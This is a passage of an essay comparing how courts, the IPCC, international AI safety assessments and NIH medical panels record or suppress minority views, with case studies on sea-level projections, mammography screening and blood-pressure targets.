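A more sympathetic comment, *Independence and Impartiality in The Judicial Trilemma*, argues that nobody can tell how publicity affects independence without knowing how judges are held to account. The counterexamples don't refute that point, and the Strasbourg results support it. The claim that a court can have only two of the three values is too strict, because judges face pressures unrelated to reappointment and each value comes in degrees. But there is good evidence, mainly from one court, for the narrower warning against combining public votes with renewable terms.

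### Publishing a dissent without a name

A court can disclose a disagreement without naming the judges who dissented. Klatt lists twelve German states whose constitutional courts allow separate opinions, and the court in one of them, Bavaria, publishes these opinions without the author's name. The Federal Constitutional Court can also disclose a vote of 5 to 3 without naming the three. Either option gives readers some of the information in a signed dissent while leaving a government less to use against a judge.

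Outsiders can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous opinion. The Federal Constitutional Court usually keeps the reporting judge's name confidential, but each judge handles a published list of subjects. Engel matched decisions to those lists using a dictionary of keywords, with a language model for the doubtful cases. The method picked the right judge in 78.26% of the cases where the name was known. Other researchers have used writing style to identify who wrote unsigned American opinions. An anonymous dissenter on a small court may therefore be easy to identify.

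Signed dissents show directly where individual judges stand. Voeten's *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* used dissents at the European Court of Human Rights to place its judges on a scale from activism to restraint. A government could do the same when choosing whom to reappoint, which is a good reason to combine signed dissents with non-renewable terms.

### What a single judgment gains and loses

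A single judgment makes the law easier to find. Klatt writes that English judges traditionally gave their opinions one after another, so lawyers had to add them up to learn what the court had decided. Lord Mansfield, who became chief justice of the King's Bench in 1756, persuaded his colleagues to issue one anonymous opinion, mainly because merchants needed to know the rules. Merchants liked the change and brought the court many more cases, but his successor went back to separate opinions. A national judge who asks the EU Court of Justice what an EU rule means has the same reason to prefer one answer.

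The disadvantage is that judges who disagree must share a text. A Luxembourg judge who loses the argument can only try to get the objection into the judgment. The others might add a qualification, leave out a step in the reasoning, or choose a phrase that each side can read in its own way. American judges also soften opinions to avoid a dissent, but a colleague who still disagrees can publish one. When a Luxembourg judgment skips a step, readers can't tell whether the judges overlooked it or couldn't agree on it.

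The drafts are secret too, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, has described how the judges there go through the reporting judge's draft together and remove anything markedly individual. That might improve the text or make it blander, but a judge on that court can at least put an argument that was removed in a separate opinion.

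Some of those opinions have later become law. In 1995 the Karlsruhe judge Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde objected to his colleagues' statement that taxes on wealth and income together should take at most about half the return on a person's assets. In 2006 the same senate held that the constitution sets no such general ceiling. Later judges and lawyers could not have cited the same objection from a judge in Luxembourg, because the court there publishes no separate opinions.

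The Luxembourg court partly makes up for this with its Advocates General, who are members of the court but do not vote. Before the judges deliberate on a case that raises a new point of law, an Advocate General publishes a reasoned opinion on how they should decide it. In 2013 Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen advised that people had no general right to make Google remove links to lawful information about them. The judges ruled in 2014 that Google must sometimes remove such links, but readers can still find a full argument for the other side in his opinion.

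An Advocate General's opinion differs from a dissent because it is written before the judgment and can't respond to the court's reasons. If the Advocate General agrees with the majority, the minority's view may not appear anywhere. Advocates General also sign their opinions and serve renewable terms, which exposes them to the pressure that secrecy is supposed to remove for judges.

Readers can find at least some of the other rejected arguments in the case file. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Transparency Policy*, EU rules on access to documents do not cover its judicial work. But under a recent reform, the court publishes the written arguments submitted in cases that national courts refer to it, unless the party or government that wrote them objects. These documents show which arguments the judges received, but not whether any judge agreed with an argument the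 court rejected.

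## Climate and AI assessments written as one agreed text

The judges in Luxembourg have to decide who wins, and their single judgment does not show how sure they were. Scientists who assess evidence for governments often publish a single text too, but they can state how sure they are of each finding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has detailed rules for this. Two newer assessments of AI handle disagreement differently. One lets advisers add reservations under their own names, and the other has a general disclaimer.

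### How the IPCC agrees on a text

The IPCC reviews published studies in cycles of six to seven years and does no research of its own. Its authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, picks a team for each chapter. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, who dealt with more than 78,000 comments. The IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies, so anyone can look up a reviewer's objection, but few officials will search through that many comments to find it.

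Officials are much more likely to read the Summary for Policymakers than the full report. The authors draft it, and government delegates then have to approve each line by consensus. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, but they can't make a government accept a sentence it dislikes. In 2014 some governments objected to charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts were cut from the summary on limiting climate change but stayed in a longer technical summary. Line-by-line approval therefore lets a minority remove material that nearly everyone else accepts.

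According to Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, the IPCC's procedures allow delegates who lose an argument over the summary to file a formal minority report, but hardly anyone does. Observers and participants disagree about whether the consensus contains only what nearly all the scientists can accept or captures the full range of expert opinion. In the most recent completed assessment cycle, chapter teams had guidance to seek the "full range of views", but it did not explain how.

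### The scales for confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out standard terms for IPCC authors to describe their certainty. A chapter team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement on it as low, medium or high. The team then uses these two ratings to judge its confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should both raise confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings without a confidence level.

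If the team can put a number on a finding, it can also use a likelihood term.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Under the guidance, authors should not treat confidence as a probability, because confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse. Someone about to roll a fair die can have very high confidence that a six is unlikely, because they understand dice well and the probability is about 17%. A climate scientist can think an outcome is likely but have low confidence in that estimate, because it comes from one model that nobody has tested much.

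These terms are a big improvement on words like "possible" or "significant", which readers can interpret differently. But they describe the evidence and the group's overall judgment without identifying anyone who disagrees. Suppose ten authors each estimate the chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse this century. If all ten say 8%, the team will report that collapse is very unlikely. If nine say 2% and one says 60%, the average is 7.8%, and a team that relies on the average will choose the same words. The lone author may have misread a study or may know of a process that the other nine left out. The team could add "medium agreement", but a reader still could not tell whether one author disagreed or four, or what they disagreed about.

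Mastrandrea and colleagues ask each team to give a "traceable account" in its chapter of how it weighed the evidence and the degree of agreement. For instance, if a quantity might rise or fall, the team should describe the evidence or conditions for each outcome. A careful reader can therefore learn why scientists disagree, but usually not how the team's own members were split.

The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it, and then become overconfident. One remedy it suggests is for each author to write down an individual assessment of the uncertainty before the group talks. Kaesberg and colleagues tested a similar remedy on AI agents by having each agent draft an answer independently. The IPCC guidance does not ask teams to publish the individual assessments, however, so this step helps protect minority views during discussion but does not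 put them on record.

### Sea level in the 2007 and 2021 reports

The IPCC's 2007 summary projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range came from models and covered the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions, and the gradual response of the ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica. It left out the possibility that the ice sheets would slide into the sea much faster.

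Scientists already had reason to worry about this. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating platform of ice on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce the collapse or the speedup.

The omission made the new range look reassuring. The previous report, in 2001, had treated uncertainty differently and given a range of 9 to 88 cm, so an official who compared the two ranges would have thought that the worst case had improved by 29 cm. The 2007 summary stated that scientists understood the ice sheets too poorly to give an upper bound, but it gave this warning in words, while the 59 cm was a number that the official could copy straight into a plan for a sea wall.

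Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints much of the article, including their complaint that caveats in the chapters are often cryptic or missing in the summaries. The 2001 summary gave a figure for what the West Antarctic ice sheet might add to sea level after 2100. The 2007 summary did not mention that ice sheet, even though it holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Oppenheimer and colleagues presumed that the scientists could not agree because the models had proved inadequate. They thought the IPCC could have used other methods, such as expert elicitation, in which researchers ask experts individually for their estimates.

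The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) made a similar complaint, conceding that scientists' caution has its merits but warning that "we may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters". A letter in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), took the other side. It called several of Oppenheimer and co-authors' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

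Whether a minority report would have helped depends on which side is right about the cause. If the authors had competing estimates and could not choose between them, they could have printed all of them. If nobody had an estimate worth printing, a minority report would not have contained a better number, and the authors were right to give a warning in words. The published summary doesn't show which was the case. Either way, the authors could have put the warning next to the range every time they gave it, so that anyone copying the range would also see the warning.

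Agreement among models can also mislead. The 2007 report's estimates of how warming affects the carbon cycle came largely from models that left out poorly understood processes, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. Oppenheimer and co-authors point out that these models also made similar assumptions about how soils respond to heat. Models with the same gaps and similar assumptions can all make the same error, as can copies of one AI model.

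Something similar had happened earlier in assessments of the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone depletion with models of gas chemistry. Nearly all the models omitted reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had discounted. In 1985 other scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the omitted reactions turned out to explain it. Some researchers had been concerned about those reactions, but assessments generally played down the uncertainty until the ozone hole appeared. This is a better example than sea level of a minority concern that existed but did not reach readers, although people remember it, like *Plessy*, because the minority was right.

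The 2021 report dealt with the ice sheets differently. Its summary gives a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 cm above the 1995 to 2014 average by 2100 under very high emissions. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, and marks this statement "low confidence". In the summary's chart of future sea level, a dashed line well above the shaded likely range shows what could happen if the ice sheets break up quickly. The line is based on estimates from individual experts, as Oppenheimer and co-authors had proposed, and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse into the sea.

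Under the 2010 guidance, authors were already expected to describe unlikely outcomes that would do great damage, and could present low-confidence findings on matters of major concern if they explained why. Without the dashed line, a reader might mistake the likely range for the full range, although "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. A council building a footpath can reasonably plan for 1 metre, but an engineer choosing a site for a nuclear power station should find out what would happen at 2 metres, and can now see from the summary that 2 metres is worth considering.

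So a group can agree on a single text without hiding what it doesn't know, provided its members can agree on how to describe the uncertainty. The 2021 authors had to agree only that nobody could exclude a collapse of the ice cliffs, not on whether it would happen. Readers still can't tell how many authors took the higher figure seriously, and some readers would find that number useful as evidence.

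The IPCC plans to give such outcomes more space in its current cycle. In early 2025 governments approved an outline for the next report on the physical science that includes a separate chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points, and events that are unlikely but would have a large impact.

### The case for speaking with one voice

The IPCC's founders had good reasons to want a single text. Its first chairman, Bert Bolin, thought public understanding of climate science was in chaos in 1988 and wanted to bring some order to it. In the foreword to the first report, published in 1990, the co-chair John Houghton admitted that there was "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate", but still called the report an authoritative statement of the scientific community's views.

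Hulme explains the reasoning behind this position. If science leads from the same evidence to the same conclusion, experts who still disagree may not have tried hard enough to reconcile their views, or may have let their values or interests affect their reasoning. A single text also prevents each government from picking the scientist it likes best. The approach seems to have worked, at least at first. Even Oppenheimer and co-authors credit the first report with helping to start the negotiations that led to the UN's climate convention, and the second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol.

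If a panel's authority comes from unanimity, a single credible dissenter can damage it. Hulme notes that many of the IPCC's critics, like its defenders, assume that proper science ends in agreement, so they think one dissenter is enough to discredit a finding. Courts avoid this problem because nobody expects a ruling to be unanimous, and a 5 to 4 decision still binds everyone. Some philosophers argue that demanding consensus makes panels appear to agree when they don't.

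Oppenheimer and co-authors did not fault the IPCC for seeking consensus in 1990, but they thought that by 2007 governments accepted the basic science and needed to know how bad things could get. This distinction seems sensible. A government that doubts whether emissions warm the planet mainly needs to know that nearly all the experts think they do. Once it accepts that and has to decide how high to build a sea wall, a minority's estimate of the worst case may be the most useful number in the report.

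### Named reservations in the International AI Safety Report

The organisers of the first international assessment of AI safety took the IPCC as one of their models, according to a UK government press release. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support the report, and the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. A team of researchers writes it, with advice on the drafts from a panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries and international bodies.

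The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for the report. Under these rules, the report should acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree. If members of the advisory panel disagree about the report itself, the chair first tries to bring them to a consensus and, if that fails, decides what the text will contain. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

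This arrangement resembles a court with signed dissents, except that only the chair votes. The chair doesn't need the advisers' agreement, so an adviser can't block a sentence as a government can at the IPCC. But an overruled adviser can still present an objection to the reader, which should be quicker to write than a judge's dissent.

The interim report, which the UK government published in May 2024, has a page headed "Differing views" just before the glossary. It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. In the first, Seoighe worried that the report's tone was too negative. Although the text states that the future of AI is not predetermined, Seoighe thought its language could give the impression that the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In the second, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of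 generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover regulations that might reduce the risks. Seoighe also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

Neither note disputes a scientific finding. Yet the AI report's conclusion states that the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. It also states that experts have no consensus on how likely the worst risks are or when they might occur. The report names Seoighe, the one adviser who disliked its tone, but does not identify the contributors who disagreed about the risks.

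One explanation is that the body of the report already described the scientific disputes. An adviser who thinks humans are unlikely to lose control of AI has little reason to object to a text that calls the matter unresolved. Tone and omissions are harder to handle this way, because the report can have only one tone. The notes may also represent more than one person's view. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reports that Seoighe, deputy head of the funding agency Research Ireland, described his role in the full report as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts.

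The page has no reply to either note. Two pages earlier, in the chair's note, Bengio writes that a balanced discussion was especially important to him and lists topics for the next edition, such as the unequal spread of AI's benefits and its effects on the environment. Readers have to work out for themselves whether he considered the complaint about tone and why the text stayed as it was. Ginsburg had to answer Scalia's dissent, but the AI report's rules put no such pressure on the chair.

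The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), repeats the sentence about continuing to disagree near the front, again without attaching a name or a position to any of the questions. Advisers kept the right to add their own views. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, last updated in July 2025 while the 2026 edition was being prepared, still lists noting dissenting views among the procedures.

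Because adding a note is optional, silence is hard to interpret. An adviser who adds no note may accept every sentence, may not have had time to read the near-final version closely, or may not want to embarrass colleagues or a government. Dissent aversion probably affects advisers as well as judges. Asking every adviser to reply would be more informative, even if most only confirmed that they had no reservations.

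### The disclaimer in the UN panel's report

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) announced that a comprehensive one would follow in 2027.

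The designers of the AI panel kept governments away from the text. The UN's *FAQ* states that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. According to the UN's transcript of the launch, Bengio said that people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary advised the panel to separate science from policy. Governments therefore cannot strike out sentences, as some did from the IPCC's summary in 2014.

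The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) addresses its members' own disagreements only in a disclaimer, although the panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. The disclaimer describes the content as a broad consensus and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". In it, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

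Readers can learn very little from this disclaimer. It would be accurate whether each of the forty members disliked one minor sentence or fifteen of them rejected the passage on catastrophic risk. An earlier UN advisory group on AI, with different members, used almost the same words in its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The main difference is that the earlier group called its text a "majority consensus" and the panel calls its own a "broad consensus". Because the wording carried over from one group to the next, it can't be evidence of how much the members of either group disagreed.

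At the launch, Ressa said that forty scientists who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim" but build towards the centre, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern", the minimum on which all the members agree. Taken literally, this conflicts with the disclaimer, because a text that contained only what everyone accepted would not need one. Ressa may have been referring to the main findings, and the disclaimer may have been meant for the details. If she is right, though, officials should read the report as a lower bound on the members' concern, and nothing in the disclaimer would lead them to do so.

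Bengio also explained at the launch why economists disagree about the effects of AI. When researchers ask them, they usually turn out to have different expectations of what AI will be able to do in a few years. A confidence scale can't express this kind of reason, but it is useful to a minister, who can follow progress in AI to see which group of economists is turning out to be right.

The table compares what readers can learn from the three documents.

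| Document | Who settles the wording | What readers learn about disagreement | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC Summary for Policymakers | Authors and governments, by consensus | The strength of the evidence and the confidence or likelihood for each main finding | Who disagrees, and often why |
| AI safety interim report (2024) | The chair | Unresolved questions in the field, and the names and objections of advisers who ask to have them noted | Whether the other advisers agree |
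| UN panel's preliminary report (2026) | The panel's members | That some members may not accept some points | Which points, which members and how many |

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a week after the launch, for presenting "a smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate was to document disagreement. They want the panel to explain what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, set out competing views with the basis for each, and use calibrated terms for confidence and uncertainty. The article discloses that Dignum served on the earlier advisory group, whose report carried nearly the same disclaimer.

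Some of the report's smoothness may be due to haste. The members had never worked together before, and Ressa said that they wrote it in about a month and a half. They also had no set procedures. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and instead passed a vague resolution, which left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to devise the procedures. They had at least one proposal to draw on, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) from Oxford, which included voting and notes of dissenting opinions. The panel can still adopt such rules before its comprehensive report in 2027, without any government's approval.

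## Minority reports from medical panels and scientific collaborations

The UN panel may yet give its members a right to dissent, but they might not use it. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health convened expert panels on disputed medical questions. Panels that could not agree could add a minority report. Only three of their more than 160 reports included one, according to *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023), in which a philosopher argues for using minority reports more widely in science.

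### How the NIH panels worked

The organisers of the NIH Consensus Development Program borrowed from the courts. Baratz, in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*, compares the panel to a jury that heard experts testify and then gave a verdict. The hearings lasted a day and a half, before an audience of 200 to 1,100 people. On the second evening the panel met in private to finish its statement, sometimes working into the early hours. The next morning the chair read the draft aloud, the audience commented, and the panel revised the text. That afternoon its members presented their conclusions to the press. John Ferguson, who ran the NIH office in charge of the programme in the 1990s, compared its minority reports to Supreme Court dissents.

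An NIH panel did not have to be unanimous. *Consensus Development* explains that NIH defined consensus as the opinion of most of the people concerned, so some panel members could have opposed a statement that had no minority report.

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Program Function*, a chapter of a 1990 review of the programme, reports that only two statements had included minority opinions by then. One was probably the 1980 statement on cervical cancer screening, which Baratz cites as an example with dissenting views. It isn't clear which conference produced the other.

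The 1980 panel agreed that women should have their first smear test when they become sexually active, and that women over 60 could stop after two negative results. It could not agree on how often to repeat the test. The American Cancer Society had recently switched to recommending a test every three years, while the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists insisted on annual tests. According to The Cancer Letter's *Panel Waffles on One vs. Three Year Intervals for Pap Test*, the panel recommended "regular intervals of one to three years" and added that it had not agreed on the exact frequency. Doctors could tell from this wording that the experts disagreed, but not how many favoured each interval or why.

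### The 1997 split over mammograms

The third minority report, in NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997), is much more detailed. A panel of twelve had to decide whether all women in their forties should have regular mammograms, X-rays that can find breast cancer before it causes symptoms. Trials had shown that screening women aged 50 to 69 cut deaths from breast cancer by about a third, but the results for younger women were less clear. Ten members declined to recommend screening for everyone in that age group. The other two, the radiologist Daniel Sullivan and the gynaecologist Ruthann Zern, signed a minority report in favour of it.

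| Issue | Ten members | Two members |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from breast cancer | 16% fewer after about 10 years (range 2–28%) | 17% fewer, probably an underestimate |
| Abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts | Some may never spread, so women risk needless treatment | Finding them early is a benefit |
| Radiation | Possibly 1 extra death per 10,000 women | No measurable harm |
| False alarms | Up to 3 in 10 women over a decade | A real risk, but only slightly higher than for women in their fifties |
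| Advice | Each woman should decide for herself | Doctors should encourage routine screening |

The two sides had almost the same estimate of how much screening reduced deaths but interpreted it differently. The majority pointed out that many women in the trials kept having mammograms after they turned 50, which might account for some of the benefit. It also expressed the benefit in absolute terms, estimating that doctors would have to screen about 2,500 women regularly to extend one woman's life. The minority thought that flaws in the trials made the benefit look smaller than it was. The majority acknowledged several such flaws, including that some women assigned to screening never went.

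The two sides also disagreed about how much evidence a recommendation needs. The majority argued that advice to a whole population of healthy people requires the strongest evidence, so a doctor might reasonably recommend a mammogram to one patient even though the panel could not recommend it to all. Sullivan and Zern rejected this distinction. They wrote that if a recommendation was right for a 45-year-old relative, they would make the same one to 45-year-old women in general. Readers could not have learned this from the 10-to-2 vote count alone. With both texts, they can accept the majority's figures and still prefer the minority's standard.

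In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, Pamuk explains why scientific advisers can't avoid such choices. No amount of evidence proves a generalisation, so advisers have to judge when they have enough, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A woman who fears cancer much more than an unnecessary biopsy will want a mammogram on weaker evidence than a woman with the opposite priorities. A panel that publishes only its conclusion has weighed those mistakes for her without showing her how.

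All twelve members had supported the draft when the conference ended in January. CancerNetwork's *NIH Consensus Development Statement Sparks Rancor* describes passionate criticism from cancer specialists, including Richard Klausner, the director of the National Cancer Institute, who publicly disagreed. Sullivan and Zern broke with the majority in the following weeks. They may have had doubts all along and lacked the time to press them, or the criticism may have persuaded them. Either way, the unanimous vote in January was a poor guide to what the panel thought a few weeks later.

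Under NIH's later rules, their dissent might have come too late. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* allowed about six weeks between the draft and the final report, but only to correct errors and clarify the text, not to change the findings.

Official advice soon moved towards the minority's position. Klausner asked the cancer institute's advisory board to consider the question, and in March 1997 the board recommended mammograms every one to two years for women in their forties. The minority report probably had little influence on this change, since Diagnostic Imaging's *Discord over breast screening continues* reports that Klausner made the request in response to the outcome of the conference, when the panel was still unanimous.

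### Why there were only three

Three minority reports in more than 160 statements is a very small number, given that NIH chose topics partly because they were controversial. If each of twelve panel members independently had a 5% chance of disagreeing with the final statement, at least one member would disagree with 46% of the statements. For that figure to be 2%, roughly the share of statements that had a minority report, each member's chance of disagreeing would have to be about one in 600. Members who spend three days together don't form their views independently, and discussion must have settled some disagreements, but it is hard to believe that it settled nearly all of them.

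NIH chose panels that were likely to agree. Some early panels had equal numbers of advocates on each side, but their discussions tended to become unproductive, so the organisers switched to experts who had never published a position on the topic. They also preferred questions that did not depend on value judgments, and sometimes left out awkward questions. Baratz gives the example of a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness. The planners dropped the question of whether aspirin was linked to it because there was no scientific answer yet. After the audience and some panel members objected, the panel added a short section on aspirin. Within a year, another government health agency had made a fairly definitive statement on the link.

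Pressure probably explains much of the rest. The National Academies reported repeated complaints that the programme submerged or obscured minority views, and cited one account of "grueling" drafting sessions. A member who was still unconvinced at midnight had to hold up the statement, write a separate one or give way. A busy appeals judge faces a similar choice but has weeks to make it.

Members are even less likely to object if someone asks them one at a time whether they would oppose a plan that is already under way. Pamuk describes how this happened in 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base. A committee of vaccine experts first recommended producing a vaccine but not giving it to anyone yet. The director of the Centers for Disease Control, who wanted to vaccinate the whole population, then telephoned the members and asked whether they would oppose doing so. All of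 them agreed or at least went along. About 40 million people got the vaccine, which turned out to be associated with a rare nervous system disease, and the pandemic never came. The director's question could not separate members who supported mass vaccination from those who merely didn't want to block it.

The National Academies' reviewers wanted each NIH statement to define consensus and report how much agreement the panel had reached. They recommended printing well-reasoned minority opinions or, if there were none, saying so. That one-sentence note would make it easier to tell whether a missing minority opinion meant that nobody had dissented. They also suggested assigning one member to play devil's advocate. The reviewers reported their own disagreement about whether a panel's chair should help plan its conference, stating that a majority thought the benefits outweighed the risks and that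 some members did not.

This advice does not seem to have led to many more dissents at NIH. The 1997 minority report was the third in 103 conferences, and if Dang's count is right, there were no others in the nearly sixty conferences that followed.

### The blood-pressure dissent of 2014

The NIH programme at least printed its minority reports with the majority's text. When a panel on high blood pressure split in 2014, the dissenters had to publish in a different journal.

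The dispute was about systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading. The previous American guideline had told doctors to bring it below 140 millimetres of mercury in most adults. The new one told them to start drug treatment at 150 in people aged 60 and over, and to aim for a reading below that. The physician's blog post *Should divided guideline panels publish minority views?* (2016) reports that five panel members disagreed and later published their own paper.

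The majority relied on randomised trials. Several had shown that older people had fewer strokes and less heart disease if doctors lowered their blood pressure below about 150. Two Japanese trials had compared a target below 140 with a slightly higher one and found no clear extra benefit. The majority saw no good reason to give older patients more drugs for an unproven benefit.

The minority replied that the Japanese trials had recorded too few strokes and heart attacks to rule out a worthwhile benefit. They thought that relaxing an established target should require at least as much evidence as tightening it, and worried that the change would undo some of the long decline in deaths from heart disease and stroke. They wanted to keep the target at 140 for people under 80.

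As with mammograms, both sides looked at the same trials and differed mainly on what doctors should do when the trials don't settle the question. The majority wanted proof before asking patients to take more drugs, while the minority wanted to keep a target that seemed to be working until there was proof for abandoning it. The guideline mentioned that the panel was not unanimous and briefly gave the minority's view, but did not name the dissenters. Most of the five are among its seventeen listed authors, so a reader who saw only the list would have assumed that they agreed.

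In November 2015 a large American trial called SPRINT reported its results. The researchers had assigned 9,361 people aged 50 or over, at increased risk of heart disease but without diabetes, to a systolic blood pressure target below either 120 or 140. They stopped the trial early, after about three years, because the lower target was clearly better. It reduced major cardiovascular events by 25% and deaths by 27%, although more patients had fainting episodes and kidney injury. SPRINT didn't test the point in dispute, because it did not compare 140 with 150. But if 120 is better than 140 for these patients, 150 is unlikely to be as good as 140.

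Guidelines changed at different times. In early 2017 the American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians still recommended a systolic blood pressure target of 150 for most people aged 60 and over, and 140 for some at higher risk. Later that year the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology drew heavily on SPRINT and set a target below 130. The family physicians moved to 140 in 2022. The heart groups' 2025 guideline keeps the target of 130 and encourages doctors to aim below 120 in patients at increased risk.

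So the targets changed because of the SPRINT trial, not the minority paper, which didn't change the guideline it criticised. The paper didn't prompt the trial either, since SPRINT had begun recruiting in 2010 with the paper's first author, Jackson Wright, among its leaders. The paper's contribution was to give doctors a published argument for staying at 140 during the nearly two years before SPRINT reported, though it is hard to know how many used it.

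Daniel Musher, an infectious-disease specialist, belonged to a working group that recommended a new pneumonia vaccine for everyone aged 65 and over, although he strongly disagreed. The guideline had no space for him to explain why. According to the blog post, his view appeared more than eighteen months later, when doctors had largely adopted the recommendation. In 2019 the government's vaccine committee withdrew the routine recommendation, mainly because vaccinating children had made the relevant infections rare in older adults.

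Musher argued that guidelines should regularly include dissents. He answered the objection that this would confuse doctors by saying that conflicting guidelines from different organisations already confused them. He thought it absurd to suppose that everyone on the American Cancer Society's committee favoured starting breast screening at 40 while everyone on the US Preventive Services Task Force favoured 50. The blogger attended the 2008 meeting where the Task Force first voted for 50, and remembers no minority view. The blogger also recalls that the panel's sixteen members usually voted unanimously, and otherwise split 15 to 1 or 14 to 2. Musher was therefore probably wrong about that vote, though members did sometimes dissent on others.

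### Many Smiles and the case for minority reports

A scientific collaboration can plan for disagreement before it has any results. The Many Smiles Collaboration brought together 21 laboratories to test whether facial expressions affect emotions, for example whether smiling makes people happier. Psychologists had argued about this for years, and the group deliberately included believers, critics and people with no strong view. Its members agreed in advance that the paper would state the majority's opinion and that anyone with a substantial objection could publish a dissent as a supplement.

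After testing just under 4,000 people, the collaboration reported in 2022 that copying a smile or deliberately making one could start or strengthen feelings of happiness. The authors still disagreed about some things, but the disagreements were small enough to describe in the main text, so nobody needed to write a minority report. According to Dang, members said the plan had made them confident that they would get credit for their work even if they could not resolve a major dispute.

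Scientists often lack that assurance. Many journals require every author to endorse the whole paper, so a researcher who rejects the main conclusion may have to remove their name from years of work. Readers then see a list of authors who all agree, partly because those who disagreed took their names off.

Dang's main argument is that readers want to know what a group of experts believes and why, and that a consensus text is a poor source for this because it contains only what every member can accept. One of Dang's examples is the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. A majority report can say more, since it doesn't have to satisfy everyone, but readers can't tell from it which evidence the other members found convincing or which of the majority's assumptions they rejected. A minority report shows them another conclusion drawn from the same evidence, which makes the limits of the majority's case easier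 to see.

Dang draws on the philosopher John Beatty and on Pamuk. Beatty argued in 2006 that the drive for consensus can hide experts' disagreements and value judgments, though he and Alfred Moore later wrote that agreement can be a sign of good reasoning. Pamuk has argued in a book that committees would be more careful about uncertainty if they knew that a dissenting member might publicly expose any overstatement. Justice Ginsburg described the same effect at the Supreme Court, which is Dang's model. The European Court of Human Rights could also have served as a model, but Dang mistakenly describes it as requiring consensus.

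The mammogram report is good evidence that dissent helps readers. It shows that the members disagreed less about the trials than about what to do with them, which readers could not have learned from the majority's conclusions alone. It is weaker evidence that dissent improves the majority's own text. The majority's chapters do not answer the minority's criticisms, and the two members broke with the majority only after the panel had finished its draft, so the threat of a dissent came too late to improve it.

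Even with a minority report, readers may not learn that members of the majority had incompatible reasons, as two of the judges did in the contract case. To find that out, they would need concurrences or each member's answer on each issue.

### Objections to minority reports

Some scientists fear that printing dissents would damage a group's cohesion. Dang replies that a dissenter who can write a minority report has less reason to quit, and that the group can finish its work without waiting for everyone to agree. Many Smiles supports the point about quitting, but it can't show how colleagues get along after publishing a serious dissent, because its members never published one. Dang agrees that the group should put a disagreement in the main text if most of it fits there.

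Cohesion also matters outside the group. Dang cites research in which even modest scientific dissent reduced public support for environmental policy. That effect is harmful when the dissent is wrong or trivial. If the dissent is sound, however, hiding it would have left the public overconfident.

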